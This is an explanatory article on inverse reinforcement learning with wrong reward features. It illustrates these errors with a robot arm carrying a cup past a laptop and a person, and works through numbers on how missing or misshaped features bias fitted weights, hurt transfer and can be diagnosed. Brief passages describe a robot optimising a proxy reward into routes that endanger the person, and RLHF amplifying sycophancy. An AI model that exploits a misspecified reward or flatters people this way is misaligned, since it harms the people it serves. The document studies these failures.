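# Wrong Reward Features in Models of Human Preferences: Effects on Inference, Transfer and Diagnosis

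## How a model of a person's preferences is built from features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores how good each situation is, and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL instead searches for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, often a person's. Engineers then give that reward to a robot as its goal, or use it to predict what the person will do next.

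In most of these methods, a designer starts by listing *reward features*, the measurable aspects of a situation that the person might care about. For a driver, these might be the distance to other cars, the speed and the position in the lane. The method then estimates from data how much each feature matters to the person. More data cannot add a feature that the designer left out or correct one that measures the wrong quantity. The method still returns an answer, which may predict the person's choices quite well until circumstances change.

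### A cup, a laptop and a person

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household task in which a robot arm has to move a cup from a shelf to a kitchen table with a laptop on it. A person guides the arm through the movement by hand once or a few times. The person wants the cup to stay away from their body, but the robot's model has no feature for that.

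A *state* is the positions of the arm, the cup, the laptop and the person at one moment. An *action* is what the arm does next. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from shelf to table. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, including states that no demonstration reached.

The robot's model has three features. Efficiency is the squared speed of the arm, added up over the movement. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table. The laptop feature measures how deep the cup goes into an imaginary sphere around the laptop, and is zero everywhere outside it. Write φ(s) for the feature values in state s, and θ for the *feature weights*, one number per feature, which give how much the feature counts and in which direction. The reward of a state is then

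R(s) = θ·φ(s),

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. The reward of a trajectory τ is the sum over its states. Because the weights stay the same throughout, one can add up the features first and apply the weights afterwards:

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ), with φ(τ) = Σ φ(s).

These totals are the trajectory's *feature counts*, and its reward depends on nothing else about the trajectory. Two movements with the same efficiency, table and laptop totals have the same reward for every θ, even if one swings hot coffee past the person's face.

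The model's *hypothesis space* is the set of all rewards it can represent with its features. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues describe a feature list as a truncation of an infinite collection of functions that would span every possible reward. The designer keeps only a few of these functions. They add that this limits the model however flexibly it combines the features. A neural network whose only inputs are the three totals cannot take the person's body into account any more than a weighted sum can.

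### Allowing for imperfect people

Nobody guides a robot arm perfectly, so the model needs a rule for how reward turns into behaviour. The usual one makes better trajectories more likely without making them certain:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(τ)).

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is divided by its sum over all available trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose a trajectory with the highest reward approaches one.

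Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm has only two routes. The direct route takes 2 units of effort and intrudes on the laptop by 3 units. The detour takes 3 units of effort and does not intrude, and both routes have the same value on the table feature. If the weights are −0.6 for effort and −0.8 for intrusion, the direct route has a reward of −3.6 and the detour −1.8, a gap of 1.8. The person then chooses the detour 86% of the time with β = 1, more than 99% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0.

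If we double both weights and halve β, the gap becomes 3.6 and β becomes one half, so their product and every probability stay the same. We can therefore infer only the product of β and θ from behaviour, and can't distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Bobu and colleagues resolve this by fixing the length of θ at one. θ then gives only the direction of the preferences, meaning how the features trade off against each other, and β gives their overall strength. Without a convention like this, a statement such as "β is low for this person" has no meaning.

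### Fitting the weights

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents the fitting procedure that much later work builds on. Its rule has no separate β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 and letting θ take any length. The procedure chooses the θ that makes the demonstrated trajectories most probable. The slope of this objective is the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the average feature counts the model predicts under its current weights. If the person intrudes on the laptop less than the model predicts, the procedure makes the intrusion weight more negative. It stops when the two sets of counts agree.

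If nine of ten demonstrations take the detour, the average intrusion is 0.3. The weights above give an expected intrusion of 0.43, so fitting lowers the intrusion weight until the model gives the detour a 90% chance, which requires a reward gap of about 2.2. Many pairs of weights produce that gap, including an effort weight of 0 with an intrusion weight of −0.73, and an effort weight of −3 with an intrusion weight of −1.73. The first pair describes someone who doesn't mind effort, and the second someone who hates it. At a second desk, where the detour takes one more unit of effort than before, the first person still takes the detour nine times in ten, while the second goes straight about seven times in ten.

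This ambiguity is a general property of IRL and arises even when the features are right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that matching feature counts is enough to imitate an expert but does not identify a single θ. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead kept all the candidates in their work on Bayesian IRL, combining prior knowledge with the demonstrations to get a probability distribution over rewards. This helps when the right reward is among the candidates, but otherwise the distribution only ranks wrong rewards.

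### Predicting a reaction

A fitted reward can also be used to predict how a person will respond to a robot. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), describe this for a robot car that shares a road with a human driver. They run IRL on recordings of the person driving near another vehicle. Given a plan that the robot car might follow, the model then computes which manoeuvre would earn the person the most reward. The robot chooses the plan that maximises its own reward given the predicted response, carries out the first step, observes the person and plans again.

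A model that predicts a person's actions by assuming that they plan to achieve a reward is called a *Theory of Mind model*. Swamy and colleagues use a version that also assumes the person knows the robot's plan in advance, which they call a very strong assumption. Their main alternative is a *black-box model*, a neural network that takes the robot's plan and both cars' recent movements as input and predicts the person's actions without modeling a reward.

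In the kitchen table example, suppose the robot plans to carry the cup close to the person's shoulder. Bobu and colleagues model a person who pushes the arm as weighing a better trajectory against the effort of pushing. If the only features are efficiency, table and laptop, pushing the cup away from the body takes effort but improves none of the feature totals, so the model predicts that the person won't push. A black-box model could in principle learn to predict the push without anyone naming body distance as a feature, if its inputs include the person's position and its training data include some pushes.

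### Where the assumption of known features came from

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to model human and animal learning and to build capable machines. They gave each state its own reward in small problems and approximated the reward by a weighted sum of features in large or infinite ones. Their main concern was that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. To choose among these rewards, they preferred those under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

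In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of "known features". They showed that a learner whose feature counts come close to the expert's will earn nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are, so the learner does not have to resolve the ambiguity about them. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration with 15 features for lanes and distances were enough to reproduce five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

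The guarantee covers every reward inside the hypothesis space. Abbeel and Ng prove a weaker guarantee for a true reward outside it, where the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward, in any state, that the features fail to express. This gives the person at the table only modest protection, since the unexpressed part is largest when the cup is at their chest. Abbeel and Ng argued that a rich enough feature set makes the assumption fairly harmless, and they left open the problem of how to construct and select features automatically.

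Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, among other things. The 22 features they could compute described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, but not stress. The model could therefore capture any effect of stress on a driver's choices only through the roads and turns associated with it.

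Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use a weighted sum of features in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The features can be written by a designer, learned by an algorithm, or extracted by a language model from a description of the task. They also assume that a list of candidate features is available from the start.

### How features can be wrong

A *missing feature* is a consideration, such as distance from the body, that the person acts on but the model does not represent. The true reward then lies outside the hypothesis space, and the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters is correct. The model can still be fitted, and fitting can give weight to a modelled feature because it varies with the missing one.

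A *superfluous feature* is one that the person does not care about. Merker and colleagues put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table in their simulated coffee-carrying task and gave the robot's model a distance feature for each. The model can still represent the correct reward by giving the apple's feature a weight of zero, so a superfluous feature alone does not make it misspecified. But if the cup happens to keep clear of the apple in a limited set of data, the model may wrongly infer that the person cares about that distance. Abbeel and Ng found a milder problem on a simulated grid of 64 regions, few of which carried any reward. Their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions mattered.

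A *wrongly shaped feature* represents the right consideration but measures it with the wrong formula. The laptop sphere may be an example. Someone who fears a spill objects to a cup anywhere above the laptop, which is why people in the 2022 experiments of Bobu and colleagues taught the robot horizontal distance. The sphere feature instead rates a cup high above the keyboard as perfectly safe. Changing the feature's weight cannot fix this, because a weight can scale a feature or flip its sign but cannot change its shape. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) traces this separation of weights and shape to Ng and Russell, who kept the combination linear and put any curvature into the features, which leaves the designer responsible for getting the curve right.

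Two other problems produce similar symptoms even when the feature list is correct. In the first, the demonstrations leave a weight undetermined. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass the laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have no attention to spare for it. To represent this difference, the paper gives each feature its own β. When the laptop's β is near zero, every laptop weight explains the demonstrations equally well, and the laptop is an *underspecified feature*. More demonstrations, made with the laptop in mind, determine the weight, but they would not help with a feature that the model lacks.

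The remaining problem is that a model can be wrong about how people plan. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three standard assumptions: that the person acts optimally, that they follow the noisy rule above, or that they follow a related rule that keeps behaviour as random as the reward allows. Human behaviour is more complicated than any of these. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy but otherwise optimal planning assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the model treats the whole episode as noise, and its estimate of how much the paper matters to her returns to about where it began. The model includes the right feature,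 the value of a finished paper, but its assumptions about planning leave out procrastination.

### Four suspects

Suppose the robot carries the cup past the person's chest and the person shoves it away, contrary to the model's prediction. The features may be wrong, but the error could also have other causes. There may have been too few demonstrations, or none in which the person sat close to the path. The optimiser may have failed. Bobu and colleagues could not compute their probabilities exactly, so they used 1,500 sample trajectories in place of all possible ones, and Swamy and colleagues report that short planning horizons and local optima affected their results. The person may also be inconsistent, and this shove a lapse.

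The fitted model does not show whether a poor fit comes from imperfect demonstrations or from a planner that captures only part of what matters. Ziebart and colleagues give both as reasons why no reward may make the observed behaviour look optimal, and the noisy choice rule accounts for both in the same way. A clumsy demonstrator would produce a low β, but so would a careful one who is avoiding something the model cannot represent. Bobu and colleagues try to use a low β as a warning sign, but they concede that a person can want something outside the hypothesis space while some hypothesis inside it explains the input fairly well. The error then looks like slight noise.

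## What fitting does when a feature is missing

When a model lacks a feature that the person cares about, the fitted weights still follow a rule that statisticians worked out between the 1960s and the 1980s. Two examples, small enough to check with a calculator, show how the rule affects a model of preferences.

### A stand-in for body distance

Take the robot arm again and reduce each decision to two routes, A and B. The body feature is +1 if A keeps the cup farther from the person's body and −1 if B does. The laptop feature records in the same way which route stays farther from the laptop. With only two options, the noisy choice rule becomes

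P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)),

where g is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and β is 1. Economists call this a *logit* model. Suppose the person cares only about body distance and gives it a weight of 2. Then g is either 2 or −2, and the person takes the route farther from their body 88% of the time.

The model has only the laptop feature. The laptop usually sits in front of the person, so the two features agree in 90% of the choices. The person therefore takes the route farther from the laptop with probability

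0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 ≈ 0.805,

and the laptop weight that reproduces this frequency is ln(0.805/0.195) ≈ 1.42. With enough data, that is the weight fitting returns, although the person's true laptop weight is zero. Laptop distance has become a *stand-in feature*, one that receives weight because it is correlated with a missing one.

The predictions show no obvious sign of a problem. The model predicts 80% of choices correctly, which matches the 80% probability it assigns to its predicted route. A model with the correct feature would predict 88% correctly. The predicted and observed laptop feature counts also match, as the fitting procedure requires. The mismatch is in how often the person takes the body-friendly route, which the model never computes. The person takes it in 88% of choices, but the model's probabilities imply 74%.

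If the laptop is moved to the far side of the table, the two features agree in only 10% of choices. The person's preferences are unchanged, but they now take the route farther from the laptop only 20% of the time. The model still gives that route a probability of 80%, so it predicts worse than a coin flip. Refitting on the new choices gives a laptop weight of −1.42, so the person who seemed to be protecting the laptop now seems to prefer routes closer to it.

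The weight of 1.42 therefore depends on both the person and the furniture. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point for linear regression that an analyst can no longer ignore how the input variables are distributed once the true relationship departs from the model's form. Similarly, a model of purchases that omits product quality can make buyers seem almost indifferent to high prices.

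### Where more data leads

The number 1.42 is the best the model can do by a particular measure of distance. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the true choice probabilities p to the model's probabilities q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over the possible choices y. It is the average, over what the person actually does, of the log of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. For a model that covers many situations, one averages it over those situations too.

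Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) briefly derive why this distance matters. Fitting picks the parameters that maximise the average log-probability of the recorded choices. As the data grow, that average approaches its expected value, which equals a constant that depends only on the person, minus the KL divergence. In the long run, maximising the probability of the choices therefore minimises the divergence. If the hypothesis space contains the truth, the minimum is zero and fitting finds the truth. Otherwise, fitting finds the closest member of the space. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) sets out the conditions for this result, including that a single closest member exists. Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, notes that some forms of misspecification prevent even convergence to a closest member.

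In the example, the divergence is lowest at a laptop weight of 1.42, where it is 0.129 per choice. A million more choices will determine that weight to within about 0.005 but will not reduce the divergence.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for whole trajectories and rewards that are weighted sums of features. Up to constant factors, their bound on the divergence between the expert's behaviour and the fitted model's has two parts: the divergence of the best reward in the class, which does not depend on the number of demonstrations n, and a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The bound holds even when no reward in the class explains the expert. A similar result holds for comparisons between trajectories. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact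 Dynamics*, study a learner that computes its features from an estimate of the world's hidden state, so the features are slightly wrong. More human comparisons shrink the part of their error bound due to sampling, but the part due to the mismeasured features remains.

A Bayesian method can express doubt through its probability distribution over rewards, but it doesn't check whether any of its hypotheses is correct, a criticism Bobu and colleagues make of earlier robot-learning methods. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that such a distribution ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior and the actual source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the analysis to much more flexible models in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, and again the probability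 gathers near the points of smallest KL divergence.

In the laptop example, 100 choices typically give a 95% interval for the laptop weight of about 0.9 to 1.9, and 10,000 choices narrow it to about 1.37 to 1.46. The true value, zero, is already outside the interval after 100 choices, and more data only strengthen the apparent evidence against it. The intervals do cover the closest value, 1.42, about 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that under misspecification, a Bayesian interval's actual coverage of even the closest value can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

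According to Berk's abstract, the set of closest values can contain more than one point, and the posterior then need not settle. Suppose a robot considers only two laptop weights, +1 and −1, at a table where the laptop and body features agree half the time. Each choice is equally likely to shift the odds toward either weight, by a factor of about 2.7. After thousands of choices, these random shifts have usually made the robot nearly certain of one of two equally bad answers, and later choices may make it nearly certain of the other.

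### A consistent person who looks careless

In the second example, the missing feature varies independently of the one in the model. The person gives body distance and laptop distance a weight of 2 each. When the two features agree, which happens half the time, g is 4 or −4 and the person takes the better route 98% of the time. When they disagree, g is zero and the person picks either route with equal probability.

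A model with only the laptop feature averages over these cases. The person takes the route farther from the laptop (0.98 + 0.50)/2 ≈ 74% of the time, which gives a fitted weight of 1.05. The weight on laptop distance has fallen by almost half, even though laptop distance carries no information about body distance and so cannot act as a proxy for it.

In ordinary linear regression this would not happen. Leaving out a variable that is uncorrelated with the others makes the fit noisier but does not bias the remaining coefficients. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed that models of binary choice lack this protection. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces their argument. One can write the logit model as a person who adds random noise to g and takes A if the total is positive. The data do not reveal the scale of that noise, so the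 model fixes its variance, at about 3.29. If the analyst drops a feature, its contribution joins the noise, and the real variance is now larger than 3.29. The model cannot enlarge its noise, so it shrinks its weights instead, by a factor of

1 / √(1 + w²v/3.29),

where w is the weight of the omitted feature and v its variance. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards zero *attenuation*.

With w = 2 and v = 1, the formula predicts a laptop weight of 1.34, but the exact answer is 1.05. The formula is off because it accounts for the amount of extra noise but not its shape, and a two-valued feature adds noise shaped very differently from the logistic noise the model assumes. Cramer's simulations show the same gap. He fitted 100 samples of 3,000 choices, leaving out a feature whose omission should have shrunk the remaining weight to 0.70 of its value according to the formula. The weight fell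 to 0.66 of its value when the omitted feature had a normal distribution and to 0.61 when it took two values equally often.

When a feature is missing, the remaining weights keep their relative sizes, so the model still trades off the features it has in about the right proportions. In Cramer's simulations, the average effect of the remaining feature on choice probabilities barely changed, staying at 0.129 in the normal case. The model therefore still describes how much laptop distance affects this person's choices on average at this table.

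The fit underestimates how reliable the person is. With θ fixed at length one, a person who cared only about the laptop, with weight 2, would have a β of 2. This person's choices are, if anything, more sharply driven by reward, yet they get a fitted β of 1.05, the same as someone who cares only about the laptop and chooses carelessly.

The mistakes do follow a different pattern from a careless person's. A careless person would pass up the laptop-friendly route about a quarter of the time wherever their body was. This person passes it up 2% of the time when the body feature agrees and 50% of the time when it disagrees. Anyone who records body distance can see the difference. It also matters as soon as the robot moves. At a desk where both routes pass equally far from the body, the person takes the laptop-friendly route 88% of the time, but the old model still predicts 74%, so the person seems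 to have become more rational.

### Too many features, or the wrong shape

Superfluous features do much less damage than missing ones. With twenty irrelevant distances added to body distance, the KL divergence still reaches its minimum of zero at the true weights. Fitting therefore approaches those weights, provided that the features vary separately enough that their effects can be distinguished.

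Superfluous features increase the amount of data needed. When the model is correct and actions have predictable results, the theory that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use implies that each fitted weight adds about 1/(2n) to the expected divergence, where n is the number of choices. They also prove that, under these conditions, no estimator can avoid an error in the weights that grows with the number of features and shrinks only as 1/n. Twenty superfluous features add about 0.01 to the expected divergence per choice with 1,000 choices, and about 0.001 with 10,000. Leaving out body distance in the first example adds 0.129 at any sample size.

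In a small experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), one agent uses IRL to estimate the reward of another that it cannot inspect. Adding two features with a true weight of zero led to a final score of −131.8, and adding five led to −130.9, a difference within the error ranges. Another test fixed the weights of three features at 1, although their true values were 8, 3 and 8. The score hardly suffered, because those features barely came into play in the data. The wrong weights could do more harm if the task began to involve those features more.

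A long list of features helps a designer only if it contains the missing consideration in roughly the right form. *Let's Put Garbage-Can Regressions and Garbage-Can Probits Where They Belong* (Achen, 2005) criticizes social scientists who put long lists of variables into a regression in the belief that the true ones will emerge.

Giving a feature the wrong form can matter as much as leaving it out. Suppose the robot now hands the cup to the person, who wants it at a middle distance because it may spill on them if it is too near and they can't reach it if it is too far. The middle position has a reward of 2, and the other two have a reward of 0. The model includes the right feature, distance from the body, but assumes that reward changes linearly with it. If 90% of the choices are between near and middle, and the rest are between middle and far, the person mostly picks the farther option,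 and the fitted weight per step of distance is 1.42. If the proportions are reversed, the weight is −1.42. If they are equal, the weight is zero, so distance appears not to matter even though the person cares about little else.

These numbers match the laptop example because "farther" stands in for "closer to the middle" and agrees with it in 90%, 10% or 50% of the choices. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, prove more generally that using the wrong formula for a variable is equivalent to omitting variables, namely the curved terms that the right formula would contain. Their example is a state deciding whether to attack another. Its expected payoff from attacking depends on the chance that the other side resists, multiplied by the payoff of war, so it isn't a weighted sum of the underlying variables. They found that under a wide range of quite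 reasonable conditions, a standard logit model estimates that a variable has no effect, or the opposite of its true effect, and more data does not fix this. This happened even though each variable, taken alone, always pushed the attacker's decision in the same direction.

A fitted reward can also point the wrong way because no reward of any shape fits the choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example for RLHF, which trains language models on people's comparisons of responses. Of four responses, the second usually beats the fourth, the fourth usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the second. No single score per response can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting scores rank one pair of responses below the other on average, even though a weighted average of the comparisons between the pairs favors the lower-ranked pair.

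### Reading a learning curve

A plot of prediction error against the amount of data can narrow down the possible causes of a poor fit. The usual measure is *log loss*, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. For the person who cares only about body distance, large-sample theory gives approximately these values on new choices from the same table:

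| Features in the model | 200 choices | 1,000 choices | 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body distance | 0.368 | 0.366 | 0.365 |
| Body distance and 20 superfluous features | 0.418 | 0.376 | 0.366 |
| Laptop distance only | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.494 |

The model with superfluous features starts badly but catches up. The laptop model stops improving almost at once, at a level 0.129 above the others. A curve that flattens early and stays high indicates wrong features, and a shortage of data from the same source cannot explain it.

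A plateau above zero does not show that a feature is missing, because the person's choices may be partly random. Even the correct model levels off at 0.365 for this reason. A different person, whose true weight on the laptop was 1.42, would produce exactly the curve in the last row, so an analyst who has only that row cannot tell the two people apart. The analyst can learn more by comparing the model with a second one. If adding a candidate feature lowers the plateau, the first model lacked something. The second model can also be a black-box model with access to more of the scene, though it needs data of its own.

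The optimiser is easier to rule out as the cause of a poor fit, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one standard formulation of the IRL problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local solution that is worse than the best one. Direct maximum likelihood lacks this guarantee when actions have random results. If several runs of a convex problem reach the same high loss, the optimiser is probably not the cause.

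Bobu and colleagues expect a missing feature to be harder to detect as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input from the person. It will then take a lot of input to show that no one hypothesis explains all of it.

### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue that this should worry anyone hoping to learn human values by IRL, because the model is trained to predict actions in the recorded situations and never observes the values themselves. Their examples go beyond missing features to the model's assumptions about a person's options, knowledge and plans. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew this cannot explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it may infer that they wanted a walk. A model may likewise infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords wants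 to reset them. In both cases, the model gives weight to a wrong motive because it left out something else that explains the behavior.

In their sharpest example, a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. The theory that they are working towards the goal could predict all of them, but only if it correctly describes how each task contributes to the goal. If small errors in that description make it wrong on two days, it scores 98%, and a method that selects for accuracy picks the first theory, which is wrong about what the person wants. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the selected theory predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring work.

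Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. A real student doesn't do just any boring task, and the particular way they study would reveal their goal. A model that captured the goal should therefore predict these details better than one that didn't. They call this objection reasonable but offer a counterexample from language modelling, where linguistic theory suggested that models built on grammatical trees would beat models that treat text as a simple sequence, but the sequence models predicted better.

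If the hypothesis space contains the goal theory in exactly the right form, that theory's divergence is zero, and the convergence results imply that with enough data it must overtake any theory that predicts differently. The argument therefore depends on the goal theory's form being slightly wrong, as it presumably always is with people. It also depends on few days testing the goal. If one day in three did, the goal theory would quickly overtake the enjoyment theory.

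Enlarging the hypothesis space can help when someone knows what to add. Steinhardt and Evans also fitted a second model to the behavior of Alice, who puts off her paper until the last day. This one allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give immediate costs and pleasures too much weight, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

A model can forecast behavior in familiar conditions without identifying what people value. A car that has to merge, for example, needs to predict whether the driver behind will brake, but not why. The worked examples support this. The laptop model's 80% prediction was accurate, and attenuation left the average effects intact. A designer who only wants such forecasts may have little reason to care that the true laptop weight is zero.

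The reply that "prediction is enough" fails once conditions change, as the drop from 80% to 20% shows, and a robot that acts on its predictions can change those conditions itself. It searches for plans that the model scores highly, including ones unlike anything in the recordings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this problem for rewards that combine what people find acceptable with a spurious feature that happened to accompany it in the preference data. The harder a system optimises such a reward, the more the spurious feature can influence what it selects. The paper constructs a case in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimising it lowers the true rate of acceptance. A robot arm that searches a thousand routes for the greatest laptop distance may well find one that goes past the person's ear. So prediction is enough for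 a forecaster who doesn't act on the predictions, but for a robot it is enough only if the model also predicts well in the situations the robot brings about.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case that better prediction would not fix. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the damage or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined circumstances, yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Even unlimited data from every possible situation would leave a standard IRL method with the wrong answer, so neither a missing feature nor a shift in conditions explains the error. They conclude that predicting actions is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning values. It is not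 necessary because one can know that Alice wants her paper finished without being able to predict which day she will write it.

Someone who believes that a person's values are simply whatever best predicts their choices will say that Bob does value smoking. Those who think he doesn't need a different kind of evidence about what people value. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, which assumes that these choices tend to reflect their values better. They regard turning this proposal into a practical and safe algorithm as an open problem.

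## When an inferred reward holds in a new situation

*Transfer* is the use of an inferred reward in situations, or with people, unlike those that supplied the data, as when a robot infers a reward at one kitchen table and acts on it at another. The laptop model transferred badly because it used distance from the laptop as a proxy for distance from the body, and the two were no longer correlated in the new situation. How badly such a model can fail depends on how much of the person's reward its features leave out, which can be defined exactly.

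### The part of the reward that a learner cannot see

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a learner who imitates a teacher's demonstrations but has different features from the teacher. The true reward of a state is θ*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists everything that matters to the teacher and θ* has length one. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a fixed matrix. A may delete entries of φ(s), so that the learner lacks some features, or mix them, as when a sensor registers only the sum of two distances. A can also represent a wrongly shaped feature if φ(s) contains the curved term missing from the learner's formula.

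Rewards count for less the later they come. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Let μ(π) be the average discounted feature counts under policy π, so that the policy earns θ*·μ(π). Now suppose that the learner imitates perfectly, as far as it can tell: its feature counts match the teacher's on every feature it sees. The difference d between the two full sets of counts may still be large, but A sends it to zero. The reward lost is θ*·d, and its size depends on how far θ* points in directions that A sends to zero. Haug and colleagues call this the *teaching risk*:

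ρ = max θ*·v, over all v of length at most one with Av = 0.

Since d is one of these directions multiplied by its own length ‖d‖, the loss is at most ρ‖d‖.

When A only deletes features, the risk ρ is the length of the deleted part of θ*. If a person puts a weight of 0.8 on body distance and 0.6 on laptop distance, a learner that has only the laptop-distance feature has a risk of 0.8. With twenty equally important features, leaving out one gives a risk of 0.22, and leaving out five gives 0.5.

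Theorem 1 extends the bound to imperfect imitation. If the learner's counts differ from the teacher's by less than ε on the features it sees, then

lost reward < ε/σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π).

The derivation splits d into a part visible to the learner and a hidden part that A sends to zero. The visible part gives the first term. Dividing by σ(A), the smallest factor by which A stretches any visible direction, converts the learner's mismatch into the teacher's units. This factor equals 1 if A only deletes features. The hidden part gives the second term, where diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies in that environment. More demonstrations and a better optimiser reduce ε but do not change the second term.

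The bound describes the worst case. Haug and colleagues tested it on a grid of 400 cells divided into 100 squares, each with its own feature and a random weight, and gave learners random matrices A. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners with a high risk did well anyway, especially when γ was large, because a patient learner needs to know only one place with a high reward, even a distant one.

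Computing ρ requires knowing θ* and A. A teacher who knows both, unlike a designer who doesn't know what is missing, can choose which feature to teach next by how much it lowers the risk. In 100 random grids with 70 candidate features each, this rule clearly beat random choice and nearly matched a much slower method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate.

### Perfect imitation, opposite behaviour

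The smallest example in the paper is a row of five cells. Their rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. Under the best policy, the agent moves to the right end and then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

The learner has one feature, which records whether the agent is in the middle cell. An agent that follows the best policy visits the middle cell only if it starts there or to the left. An agent that instead walks to the left end and alternates between cells 1 and 2 visits the middle cell only if it starts there or to the right. Starting positions are equally likely, so both policies give the same average count for the middle cell, and a learner that matches this count may adopt either policy.

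With γ = 0.9 and θ* scaled to length one, the best policy earns 3.9 and its mirror image earns −3.9. The middle cell has a true weight of zero, so all of θ* is hidden and ρ is 1. The bound ρ‖d‖ is 8.3, slightly above the actual loss of 7.8.

The teacher can raise this learner's worst-case reward by demonstrating a policy that earns less. If the teacher walks to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4, the only other deterministic policy with matching counts alternates between cells 2 and 3. The learner then earns at least −1.3, although the teacher's own reward falls to 1.3.

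### Why an optimal person can look suboptimal

A missing feature can also make an optimal demonstrator look suboptimal to the learner. The feature counts of each possible policy define a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points fill a region, and the best policy is the point farthest in the direction of θ*. Suppose there are two features, the region is a disc, and the learner sees only the horizontal axis, laptop distance. Every reward it can represent favours either the leftmost or the rightmost point. If the true weights are 0.6 on the laptop and 0.8 on the body, the best point is on the upper right of the rim, horizontally only 60% of the way from the centre to the right edge. Whichever laptop weight the learner tries, the demonstrator seems to earn less than the maximum reward.

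Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues makes this general. If ρ is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. (The exception is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies tie.)

The proof assumes that the region has a smooth boundary. Haug and colleagues call this a technical assumption, but the result can fail without it. With finitely many states and actions, as in their own grids, the region has flat faces and corners, and one corner can be the best point for a range of directions. If the arm has only two routes and one is better for both the body and the laptop, the person takes that one. A learner that knows only about the laptop then sees optimal behaviour, although ρ is 0.8. Apparent suboptimality can therefore be a sign of a missing feature, but a feature can also be missing when behaviour looks optimal.

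Their Theorem 2 needs no smooth boundary. It shows that some reward available to the learner, with weights of length one, makes the optimal policy look suboptimal by at most

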